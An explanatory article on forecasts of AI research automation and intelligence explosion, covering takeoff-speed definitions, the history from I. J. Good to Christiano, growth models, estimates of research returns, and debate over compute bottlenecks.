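# Forecasts of rapid AI research acceleration and of competition among AI developers

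## What is being forecast, and where the idea came from

AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Some forecasters expect it to start a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more, so progress keeps speeding up. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, some economic models predict that many years of progress at the current rate could happen within months. Many of these forecasters also expect companies and governments to race one another during this acceleration.

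These forecasts combine three questions, and people who argue about them are often answering different ones. The first is when AI will reach a stated capability, such as doing all of a company's programming. Forecasters call the answer a timeline. The second is how fast AI will improve afterwards. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them, and the shorter that period, the faster the takeoff. The third is who will be ahead at the time, and by how much.

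When human-level AI researchers arrive and how long the takeoff lasts are separate questions. Someone might expect them in 2045 with a takeoff of three months, or in 2028 with a takeoff of fifteen years. The length of the takeoff determines how much a lead matters. In AI 2027, a scenario forecast (a dated, detailed story of one possible future, offered as a forecast and not only as an illustration), the leading American developer continues despite warning signs because a Chinese rival is only a few months behind. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a blogger who worked on the scenario, applies the same reasoning to open-source models, which in 2025 trailed the leading companies' systems by a year or two. Normally that gap means the public gets the same capabilities a bit later. If the whole takeoff lasts a year or two, the leading systems pass human level while the open-source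 ones are only somewhat better than those of 2025, too weak to be a check on anyone.

### How a frontier model gets better

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, divides building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out which ideas to try next.

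A company can build a better model in two main ways. It can use more training compute, meaning more chips running for longer, or it can find better algorithms, meaning changes to the model's design or training procedure that get more ability out of the same chips. Staff come up with ideas for algorithms but can rarely tell by thinking alone whether an idea works, so they train models with and without the change and compare them. Forecasters call the chips used for these tests "experiment compute", to distinguish them from the chips that do the final training runs or serve customers.

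Effective compute rolls chips and algorithms into one number:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms

If a company trains this year's model on four times as much compute as last year's, and its new methods need only a third as much compute to reach a given level of ability, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Astral Codex Ten attributes about half of all AI scaling since 2020 to algorithmic progress.

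A weakness of the measure is that it always depends on some test of capability, because calling a method three times as efficient requires defining what counts as the same level of ability. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, conceded this in a mid-2026 update to its model and added that treating training compute as the one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Its website now leads with an index built from benchmark scores.

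### Faster researchers and faster progress

Labor uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. The pace multiplier is how many times faster overall AI progress is than at a stated earlier rate. With a pace multiplier of twelve, a year of progress at the old rate takes a month.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold uplift to putting each researcher in a "time warp bubble", where they live through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people never get ten times as much done as one.

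The pace multiplier is always smaller than the labor uplift behind it, partly because researchers improve algorithms, and better algorithms do not make chips arrive sooner. If chips and algorithms each contribute half of the growth in effective compute (counted in doublings, so that the contributions add), and chips keep growing at the old rate, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast to double the total growth rate, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. If algorithms contribute two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra arrives at the same range, 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the speedup is and how much of it AI has caused.

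The rest of the reason is that labor is only one ingredient of algorithmic progress, with experiment compute as the other. Cotra uses a simple model of a kind economists call Cobb-Douglas and gives the two about equal weight:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If the number of chips for experiments is fixed, the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of research labor, so doubling the rate takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. AI therefore has to make researchers between four and nine times faster to double the rate of overall progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a similar estimate, with a fourfold uplift making progress about 1.75 times as fast. Both figures depend on how well extra labor is assumed to substitute for extra experiments,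 which is one of the main points of disagreement between optimists and sceptics about acceleration.

A pace multiplier is also hard to interpret without its baseline. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, defines a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration relative to the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research. A comparison with last year would give a different number if AI was already helping then.

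### Two milestones

The AI Futures Project defines two milestones on the way to full automation that later forecasts repeatedly refer to. The first is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a stricter definition for calculations. The system must be able to replace all the human coders at a present-day company and code as fast as they would without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's compute.

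Such a company would still need people to tell the machines what was worth trying. The skill of choosing which experiments to run and reading their results is called research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher has this skill as well. At that point, a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the best human researchers without AI. The name is slightly overstated, because under the project's definition the system only has to match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the company's top researcher. However, it has to do so with 1% of the compute and also be able to do the Automated Coder's job.

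From that point on, human researchers no longer determine the pace of progress. If AI systems then improve their own algorithms quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. The definitions don't guarantee that this will happen. In the project's simulations, getting from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) sometimes takes months, and sometimes the acceleration dies down until more compute is available.

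Forecasters have relied on the time horizon, a measure that METR developed, to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a given reliability. An AI with a 50% time horizon of twelve hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person twelve hours. Readers easily miss that the resulting dates are conditional. Since mid-2026, the AI Futures Project has stated explicitly that it forecasts what happens if everyone goes as fast as is technically feasible. Pacing, the deliberate limiting of how fast frontier AI develops, by one company or by agreement among several, would make the dates later, and the project does not try to estimate how likely pacing is.

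### From Good to Christiano

The idea of this feedback loop is much older than today's AI companies. I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

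Good in effect disputed the idea that human designers would always be needed. His argument does not depend on whether each machine takes an afternoon or thirty years to design its successor, but it assumes that a better designer will keep ahead of the growing difficulty of the next design. Separately, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good*, an online tally of AI predictions, correctly scores this as a miss. The miss counts against his date, but not against his argument about what would happen after such a machine was built.

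In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued for several weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about how quickly an AI takeoff would happen. Yudkowsky expected it to take weeks or hours rather than years, and to be local, meaning that it would happen within one project. That project's AI would reach the point where each improvement to its own design made the next one easier, and it would leave everyone else behind before they could react. Part of his evidence came from human evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have a similar layout, yet humans can do far more, which he took to show that a modest change in design can greatly increase ability.

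Hanson accepted that growth could speed up suddenly, and thought machine intelligence might one day make the world economy double in weeks or months, but disputed that the growth would be local, meaning confined to one project. Farming and industry had each sped up growth enormously, and both had spread beyond the first village or factory because word of inventions gets out and people trade and copy them. Hanson also thought that capable minds depend more on many separately useful pieces than on a few deep insights, so a project that tried to develop every piece by itself would lose to projects that traded them. Much of the 2008 debate was therefore about who would be ahead, though people tend to remember it as an argument about speed.

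Forecasters still had no agreed scale for takeoff speed. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. AI 2027 describes a moderate takeoff by that standard, since automated research leads to superintelligence within a year in its scenario.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a test based on economic output, which statisticians try to measure. By this definition, takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes more than two decades. Christiano expected takeoff to be slow in this sense. He reasoned that before anyone builds AI powerful enough to double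 the economy in a year, someone will build AI powerful enough for growth of perhaps 50%, and that the gap between the two is more likely to be years than months. He disputed the picture of a nearly normal world in which a single project suddenly pulls away. Yudkowsky did not accept the reframing. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky's main expectation was that growth would stay at about 5% a year until everybody died.

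The historical record mostly supports forecasts of gradual change, though estimates of ancient output are rough. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and none since.

Many readers took Christiano's word "slow" to mean that powerful AI was a long way off. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that a smooth takeoff could well produce powerful AI sooner than a sudden one, because useful AI would arrive earlier and speed up the remaining progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve quite gradually and barely affect world output until it was close to transforming it, in which case Christiano's output-based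 definition would count a gradual technical change as a fast takeoff.

Other forecasters therefore measure takeoff by what AI can do, but their estimates also depend on the starting point. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures the time from when AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it can do all of them, and gives roughly even odds that this takes less than three years. If takeoff is measured by AI research tasks instead, the odds fall to about 30%. The author expects AI research to be automated ahead of the wider economy, so by the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would already be doing much of the research and progress would already be faster.

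### Why the question became pressing in 2026

For most of those years there was little to observe, and the argument relied on analogies. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at leading developers. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. At Google, the share reached 75% in April, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers still approving the results, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The OpenAI figure in Constantin's *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (2026) counts users rather than code, but it also suggests heavy use of AI. None of this amounts to an Automated Coder, because a company can have AI write 80% of its code and still depend on engineers to decide what the code is for. The share of code written by AI also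 doesn't measure how fast the models themselves are improving. An outside estimate of that speed appeared on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found, according to Scripps News, that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly as it was a year ago.

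## How AI that improves AI could accelerate progress

METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. That could happen without a runaway process, because AI tools might give research a one-time boost, after which the pace levels off or falls back. Progress will keep speeding up only if each improvement in AI helps enough with finding the next one.

A company whose AI systems do all of its research could expand its research workforce without getting new chips. If the AI researchers find a change to the algorithms that halves the compute each of them needs, the company can run twice as many of them on the chips it already owns, and this larger workforce can look for the next improvement. Discoveries that make each AI researcher faster or more capable would have a similar effect.

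Researchers make the easy discoveries first, which works against the loop. Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*: developers removed duplicated text from their training data, and they corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Nobody can make those gains again, so a workforce twice the size may face problems more than twice as hard. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses Cotra's terms for the two possible results. In a "foom", each round of improvement comes faster than the last, while in a "fizzle", AI keeps improving AI but each round takes longer.

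### The growth model

Forecasters usually analyse this contest with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Applied to AI, with experiment compute added, it reads:

growth rate of A ∝ L^a × K^(1−a) × A^(−b)

A is the level of software, scaled so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research work. L is research labor and K is experiment compute. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor matters compared with experiments, and b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. With b = 0.3, each doubling of A slows further growth by about a fifth if labor and chips stay the same. Cotra's square-root rule is this formula with a = ½ and the last term left out.

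Companies have so far made up for the slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips. The human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at a faster pace, as Cotra points out.

Once AI does all the research, L grows in step with A, because better software means more research labor from the same chips. If K stays fixed, it drops out of the proportion, leaving:

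growth rate of A ∝ A^a × A^(−b) = A^(a−b)

If a is larger than b, the growth rate rises as software improves. If a is smaller, growth slows down even though AI does all the work. If the two are equal, software keeps doubling at a steady pace. Forecasters usually express this as the ratio r = a/b, the returns to research, and ask whether r exceeds 1. This ratio is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles, so people can try to estimate it from history.

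The formula also gives the time each doubling takes. Every doubling lasts 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes four months and a = 0.6:

| b | r | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 months | 1.7 months | 0.6 months | 19 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months | 81 months |

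Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. Here, only b determines whether that takes a year and a half or almost seven years, because the company, its chips and its starting speed are the same in every row.

### What the formula ignores

With b = 0.3, the infinitely many doublings after the tenth would all fit into less than three more months. But real software has limits. Davidson and Houlden (2025) point out in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that no algorithm will ever make a basic calculator think like an expert. In their version of the model, written for the research group Forethought, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at a ceiling, so even a foom eventually ends.

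The formula also puts no limit on how fast a company can progress if it has enough AI researchers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) object that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries have to come after others. New models also take time to train. Davidson and Houlden tried a variant in which the company uses part of its software gains to shorten training runs, and their results barely changed.

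A more basic problem is that measuring software with a single number treats better AI researchers and more AI researchers as interchangeable. Ho and Whitfill say that unlimited copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli similarly objects that the standard model implies that enough freshman computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It isn't obvious which way this biases the forecasts. Extra intelligence may help research far more than extra copies, which would raise r, but intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower it.

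Finally, many sceptics deny the formula's assumption that extra labor can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, however scarce experiments become relative to labor.

### Estimating r from past research

Nobody has yet observed a fully automated laboratory long enough to measure its r, so economists estimate r from human research by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho did this for five kinds of software and, for comparison, for the productivity of the whole US economy.

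| Field | Measure of research effort | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish engine) | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | Publishing authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Publishing authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Publishing authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
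| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Publishing authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| US productivity | Spending on research, divided by wages | 0.25 | Standard error about 0.06, if research helps at all |

The ranges in the table cover 90% of the probability. Software looks better than the economy as a whole, where ideas seem to quickly get harder to find, but most of the software figures rest on very little data. For every field except chess, Erdil and colleagues had only one number for output, the average speed of improvement over several years. Chess has by far the best data, and its estimate is slightly below 1, but this depends heavily on the method. Simply dividing output growth by input growth would have given 2.4. In the US data, research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of figures are about as informative as three independent ones for separating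 a from b, and the statistics can't rule out that research effort had no effect at all.

The efficiency measures also don't quite match the A in the formula. The computer vision figure, for example, measures how efficiently a company can train a model, while the loop depends on how much research a trained model can do on a given set of chips. Epoch AI concluded that the evidence was compatible with a software-only explosion but did not strongly support one. Software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster chips let researchers try more complex algorithms.

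Eth and Davidson argued in a 2025 paper for Forethought that returns were plausibly high enough for progress to accelerate after AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden built on this by adjusting the computer vision estimate of 1.4 in several steps. They doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and raised it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. They then cut it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because new scales of hardware would no longer open up easy discoveries. Finally, they assumed that returns would worsen by 2030 as software neared its limits, which gave a median of 1.2. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 implies about a 60% chance that progress speeds up at first.

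The upward corrections nearly triple the figure and the downward ones cut it by more than two thirds, so it ends up near 1 only because large, partly guessed corrections almost cancel. Ho and Whitfill would change one of them drastically, because they estimate from OpenAI's spending and staff numbers between 2022 and 2025 that compute accounts for about two thirds of research input and labor for one third. They argue that if only labor grows, estimates that treated research input as a whole have to be divided by three, which puts all of theirs below 1.

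Davidson and Houlden cut the estimate by only a quarter at this step, from 4 to 3, because they think the most useful experiments are nearly as large as a top model's training run. Top models have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies can't run more of these experiments than before. If so, growing compute contributed less to past progress than it seems, and researchers contributed more. Dividing by three instead, as Ho and Whitfill do, would lower the estimate from 4 to about 1.3, and the next correction would lower it to 0.75. The assumption about how much past progress came from extra experiments is therefore enough on its own to change Forethought's median forecast from a foom to a fizzle. Ho and Whitfill want companies or funders to measure this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

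### How many years in one

Davidson and Houlden also estimate how big the explosion would be. They start from the day a company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much research labor, but progress speeds up far less because the company has no more compute for experiments than before. If labor and compute are equally important, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of software progress by √30, or about 5.5. Having 30 copies multiplies it by only another 2.8, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and the total speedup is about 15. Another team interviewed five AI researchers, whose answers imply speedups ranging from about 10, when asked for the total, to 28, when asked about each source of speedup separately. Davidson and Houlden chose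 a lower median of 8, within a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains.

The ceiling is the least certain of Davidson and Houlden's estimates. They put it 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point and say that this involves a good deal of guesswork. Training the AI in their scenario takes perhaps ten thousand times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning, which suggests that training could become at least that much more efficient. The limit could be higher still, because people don't live long enough to take in much data and spend little of their lives studying anything relevant to AI research.

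They then ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges:

| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The years in this table count all AI progress, and software supplied about half of that between 2020 and 2024, so three years of progress from software alone requires about six years' worth of software improvement. For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. AI 2027's median forecast is for faster progress, and Davidson and Houlden give only about a 20% chance to anything faster than that.

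Three years of progress can be compressed into one even if r is not above 1. It is enough for software progress to become more than six times as fast on the first day and stay at that speed, which the range chosen for the initial speedup makes about 60% likely. At the median values, acceleration adds little. Each doubling initially takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and after about seven doublings the approaching ceiling has reduced r to below 1. Compressing ten years into one, however, usually requires returns that stay high for a long time and a ceiling that is far away.

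The simulations also assume a sudden switch to full automation. In a variant where AI's help builds up over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 30%, though Davidson and Houlden suspect the rise comes from the more optimistic inputs they gave this variant. The gradual version looks closer to events so far, since Anthropic's progress sped up while people were still doing part of the work. Davidson and Houlden call their analysis a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and ask readers not to trust the exact figures.

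### While people still do part of the work

The simple formula applies only once AI does all of the research. Before that, the tasks AI cannot do slow down the rest. To account for this, Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, splits software progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work AI does per chip on those tasks.

An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but still has to wait for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more and more tasks and soon has too little AI labor for each. The returns on both therefore have to exceed 1, and a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. Full automation isn't necessary, as long as the share of tasks left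 to people shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons and data on how long research and software tasks take people. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion happens in 49% of the simulations. It never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but happens in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published measurements of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements would do the most to improve the estimate. The 49% is probably too high, because Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training.

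Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop of AI improving AI is already strong enough to keep speeding progress up without any growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with Epoch's index of benchmark scores and calculate that, for this to happen, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Judging by the speedups that engineers reported, the actual figure had been about 9% since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, companies in September 2026 were experiencing a real speedup, but it still depended on more chips and people to continue. Cunningham and colleagues also found signs that the figure was rising. The 9% estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it could easily be off by enough to change this conclusion.

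Cunningham and colleagues show that even full automation isn't enough to cause an explosion if ideas get harder to find too quickly, whereas Good took an explosion for granted. They add that AI might improve much faster at the kinds of optimization that AI research benefits from than at most other work, in which case an explosion inside the laboratory would have less effect outside it than the index indicates.

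### Software, chip design and chip production

Everything so far has held the number and quality of chips constant. AI could also speed up its own progress by designing better chips, or by running the factories that make chips and building more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates how likely each loop is to sustain acceleration without help from the others:

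| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Chance that it is enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms that run on existing chips | about 50% |
| Chip technology | The design of chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips | about 80% |

The feedback loops that are more likely to work are also slower. An AI company can use a better algorithm as soon as it has tested it, whereas a better chip design has to be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build. But making more of an existing chip requires no new ideas, so it hardly matters if discoveries become harder to make, which is the main threat to the software loop. More chips also ease the shortage of computing power for experiments.

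What the rest of the world sees would depend on which loop dominates. Astral Codex Ten describes the sceptics as expecting a decades-long cycle in which AI gets slightly smarter, automates slightly more of the economy, including the chip factories, and uses the results to get smarter again. In AI 2027, the software loop finishes first, leaving a data center full of superintelligent AI in a world that has otherwise barely changed. Ho and Whitfill warn that progress could then accelerate rapidly before most of the world knew about it.

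Davidson modelled the loops together in 2023 in the compute-centric framework for takeoff speeds, set out in the *Takeoff speeds report*. The report credits staff at Epoch with programming the framework as the Full Takeoff Model, including an online version where people can enter their own assumptions. The model includes hardware research and rising spending on chips, and in it AI begins to speed up progress while it can still do only some of the tasks. Davidson and Houlden's later model is narrower but treats software progress after full automation in more detail.

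A newer model adds money to the feedback loop, since a richer economy can pay for more research. In a simple simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, yet growth still becomes infinite within six years. Like the infinite doublings in the software model, this is a sign of acceleration, not a literal prediction. But it means that even if r for software is below 1 and software progress fizzles out on its own, a slower acceleration could still come through chip factories and the wider economy.

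## What could keep acceleration slow

A company that automates its research gains a huge number of researchers but no extra chips. If the new researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, progress will be little faster than before. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this bottleneck the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but gives many reasons to doubt the objection. Other sceptics point to research tasks that AI can't yet do, the time training takes, or skills that can't be learned inside a data center.

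### Waiting for chips

Both sides accept that AI research needs experiments, but they disagree about how far better thinking can replace them. Researchers with plenty of time can design an experiment more carefully, run it on a smaller model or stop it as soon as the result is clear, but they may eventually run out of such savings.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of compute, and a company responds by using 28% more compute per researcher, its elasticity is about 2.6. The elasticity is 0 if the company doesn't change the ratio at all, like a taxi firm that needs one driver for every car on the road.

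The dividing line is 1. Above it, labor and compute are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. Below it they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on the pace of progress however many researchers there are. Cotra's square-root rule assumes exactly 1. The table gives the pace of software progress, as a multiple of today's, if labor grows while compute stays fixed and the two start out equally important:

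| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Forethought quotes Epoch AI as using 0.7 as a guide, an estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, progress could never exceed about six times its current speed. But most of the rows differ little until labor has grown enormously. With ten times the labor, 0.71 gives a speedup of 2.4 and 1 gives a speedup of 3.2, a difference that would be very hard to detect inside a company. METR's finding of no clear bottleneck at Anthropic in 2026 is therefore compatible with progress reaching a low ceiling as labor grows further.

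In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made a first attempt to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 company-years of data on staff, pay, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies greatly increased their compute per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers and chips look like good substitutes.

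But the experiments may also have had to grow, because a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which the scarce input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its top model. Cheaper chips did not make those experiments cheaper, because each one needed so many more chips. In this version the elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. By this estimate, adding researchers without adding experiments would contribute almost nothing.

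The two results have opposite implications. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, software can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed staff of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant for a decade, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and only 10% on final training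 runs. The first estimate falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate chip prices differently. They call this result qualitatively similar, but it is below the dividing line in their own theory. On the table's assumptions, 0.89 would put the ceiling at about 300 times today's pace, too high to matter early on.

Forethought expects the elasticity to be higher in AI research than in manufacturing. In the manufacturing studies, the ratio of labor to capital typically varied by about a factor of two, but automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also counted only additional workers, while AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies eventually reorganize around whatever they have most of, and AI researchers might reorganize in weeks. Forethought also finds the low ceilings hard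 to believe. An elasticity of 0.7 implies that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make software improve even ten times as fast, even though they could optimize every piece of code and learn from much smaller tests.

A comment on the copy of this essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, applies the formula in reverse. If AI companies had the same staff but only a man with an abacus for computing, the formula would imply that modern chips could speed up progress only about fourfold. That is absurd, so the formula probably can't be extrapolated that far in the other direction either.

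Much of the dispute is about whether small experiments are informative enough. Better software lets a company run more experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips, which eases the chip shortage. Sceptics answer that only near-frontier experiments matter. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though the world can run fewer of those experiments than it could ten years ago because top training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also considers it a crux whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

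Some evidence favors the sceptics. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for the initial training of language models improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some good ideas apparently help only in large models. An automated laboratory with a fixed supply of chips might discover many such ideas but benefit little from them. Cunningham and colleagues also work through an extreme case in which capability stops rising until the company trains with more compute.

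Forethought thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, so an explosion could start and then run into the shortage of chips after a few factors of ten. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Whitfill has suggested in an online discussion that the elasticity may fall as labor grows. In that case, progress would "foom for a bit" and fizzle once the elasticity dropped below 1.

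### Running out of easy gains

A shortage of chips slows research more if each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last. In that case, a laboratory will slow down once it has made its experiments as efficient as it can. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in older industries, from farming to semiconductors, has required ever more research effort. The growth model already accounts for this through the exponent b, and past data on software are consistent with either outcome.

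Cunningham and colleagues add a reason to expect short bursts of acceleration. AI probably helps most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new model. Some tasks of the first kind have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. For others, further improvement stops mattering after a point. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them free without helping with the other, the cost halves and falls no further. Someone measuring progress during the burst would see real acceleration and might extrapolate it much too far.

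### Work that people still do

The same arithmetic applies to a research team. Suppose AI takes over half of the team's work and does it instantly. People still have to do the other half, so even if they all move over to it, the team can finish only twice as many projects, however much AI improves at its half. If AI instead does its half ten times as fast as people did, the team finishes 1.8 times as many projects, which is already most of the possible gain.

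This limit holds when every project needs every task in fixed amounts. Real projects can substitute some tasks for others. For example, a team that has trouble choosing between twenty ideas may be able to have AI try all twenty. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, therefore makes the speedup depend on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and how strongly the unautomated tasks hold up the others. Tadepalli also allows for partial substitution, using an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1 for research tasks.

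The reply is that the share of research left to people keeps shrinking. When it falls from a half to a tenth, the maximum speedup rises from two times to ten, and at a hundredth it is a hundred times. The work left to people therefore holds progress back severely for most of the transition, then stops doing so quite suddenly near the end. This is a good reason to forecast later dates but a poor reason to doubt eventual acceleration, unless AI can't learn to do some essential part of research.

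### Steps that have to happen in order

Ho and Whitfill point out that some discoveries have to wait for others. This applies even to a fully automated laboratory with plenty of chips. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) works out how such waits could slow or prevent an explosion.

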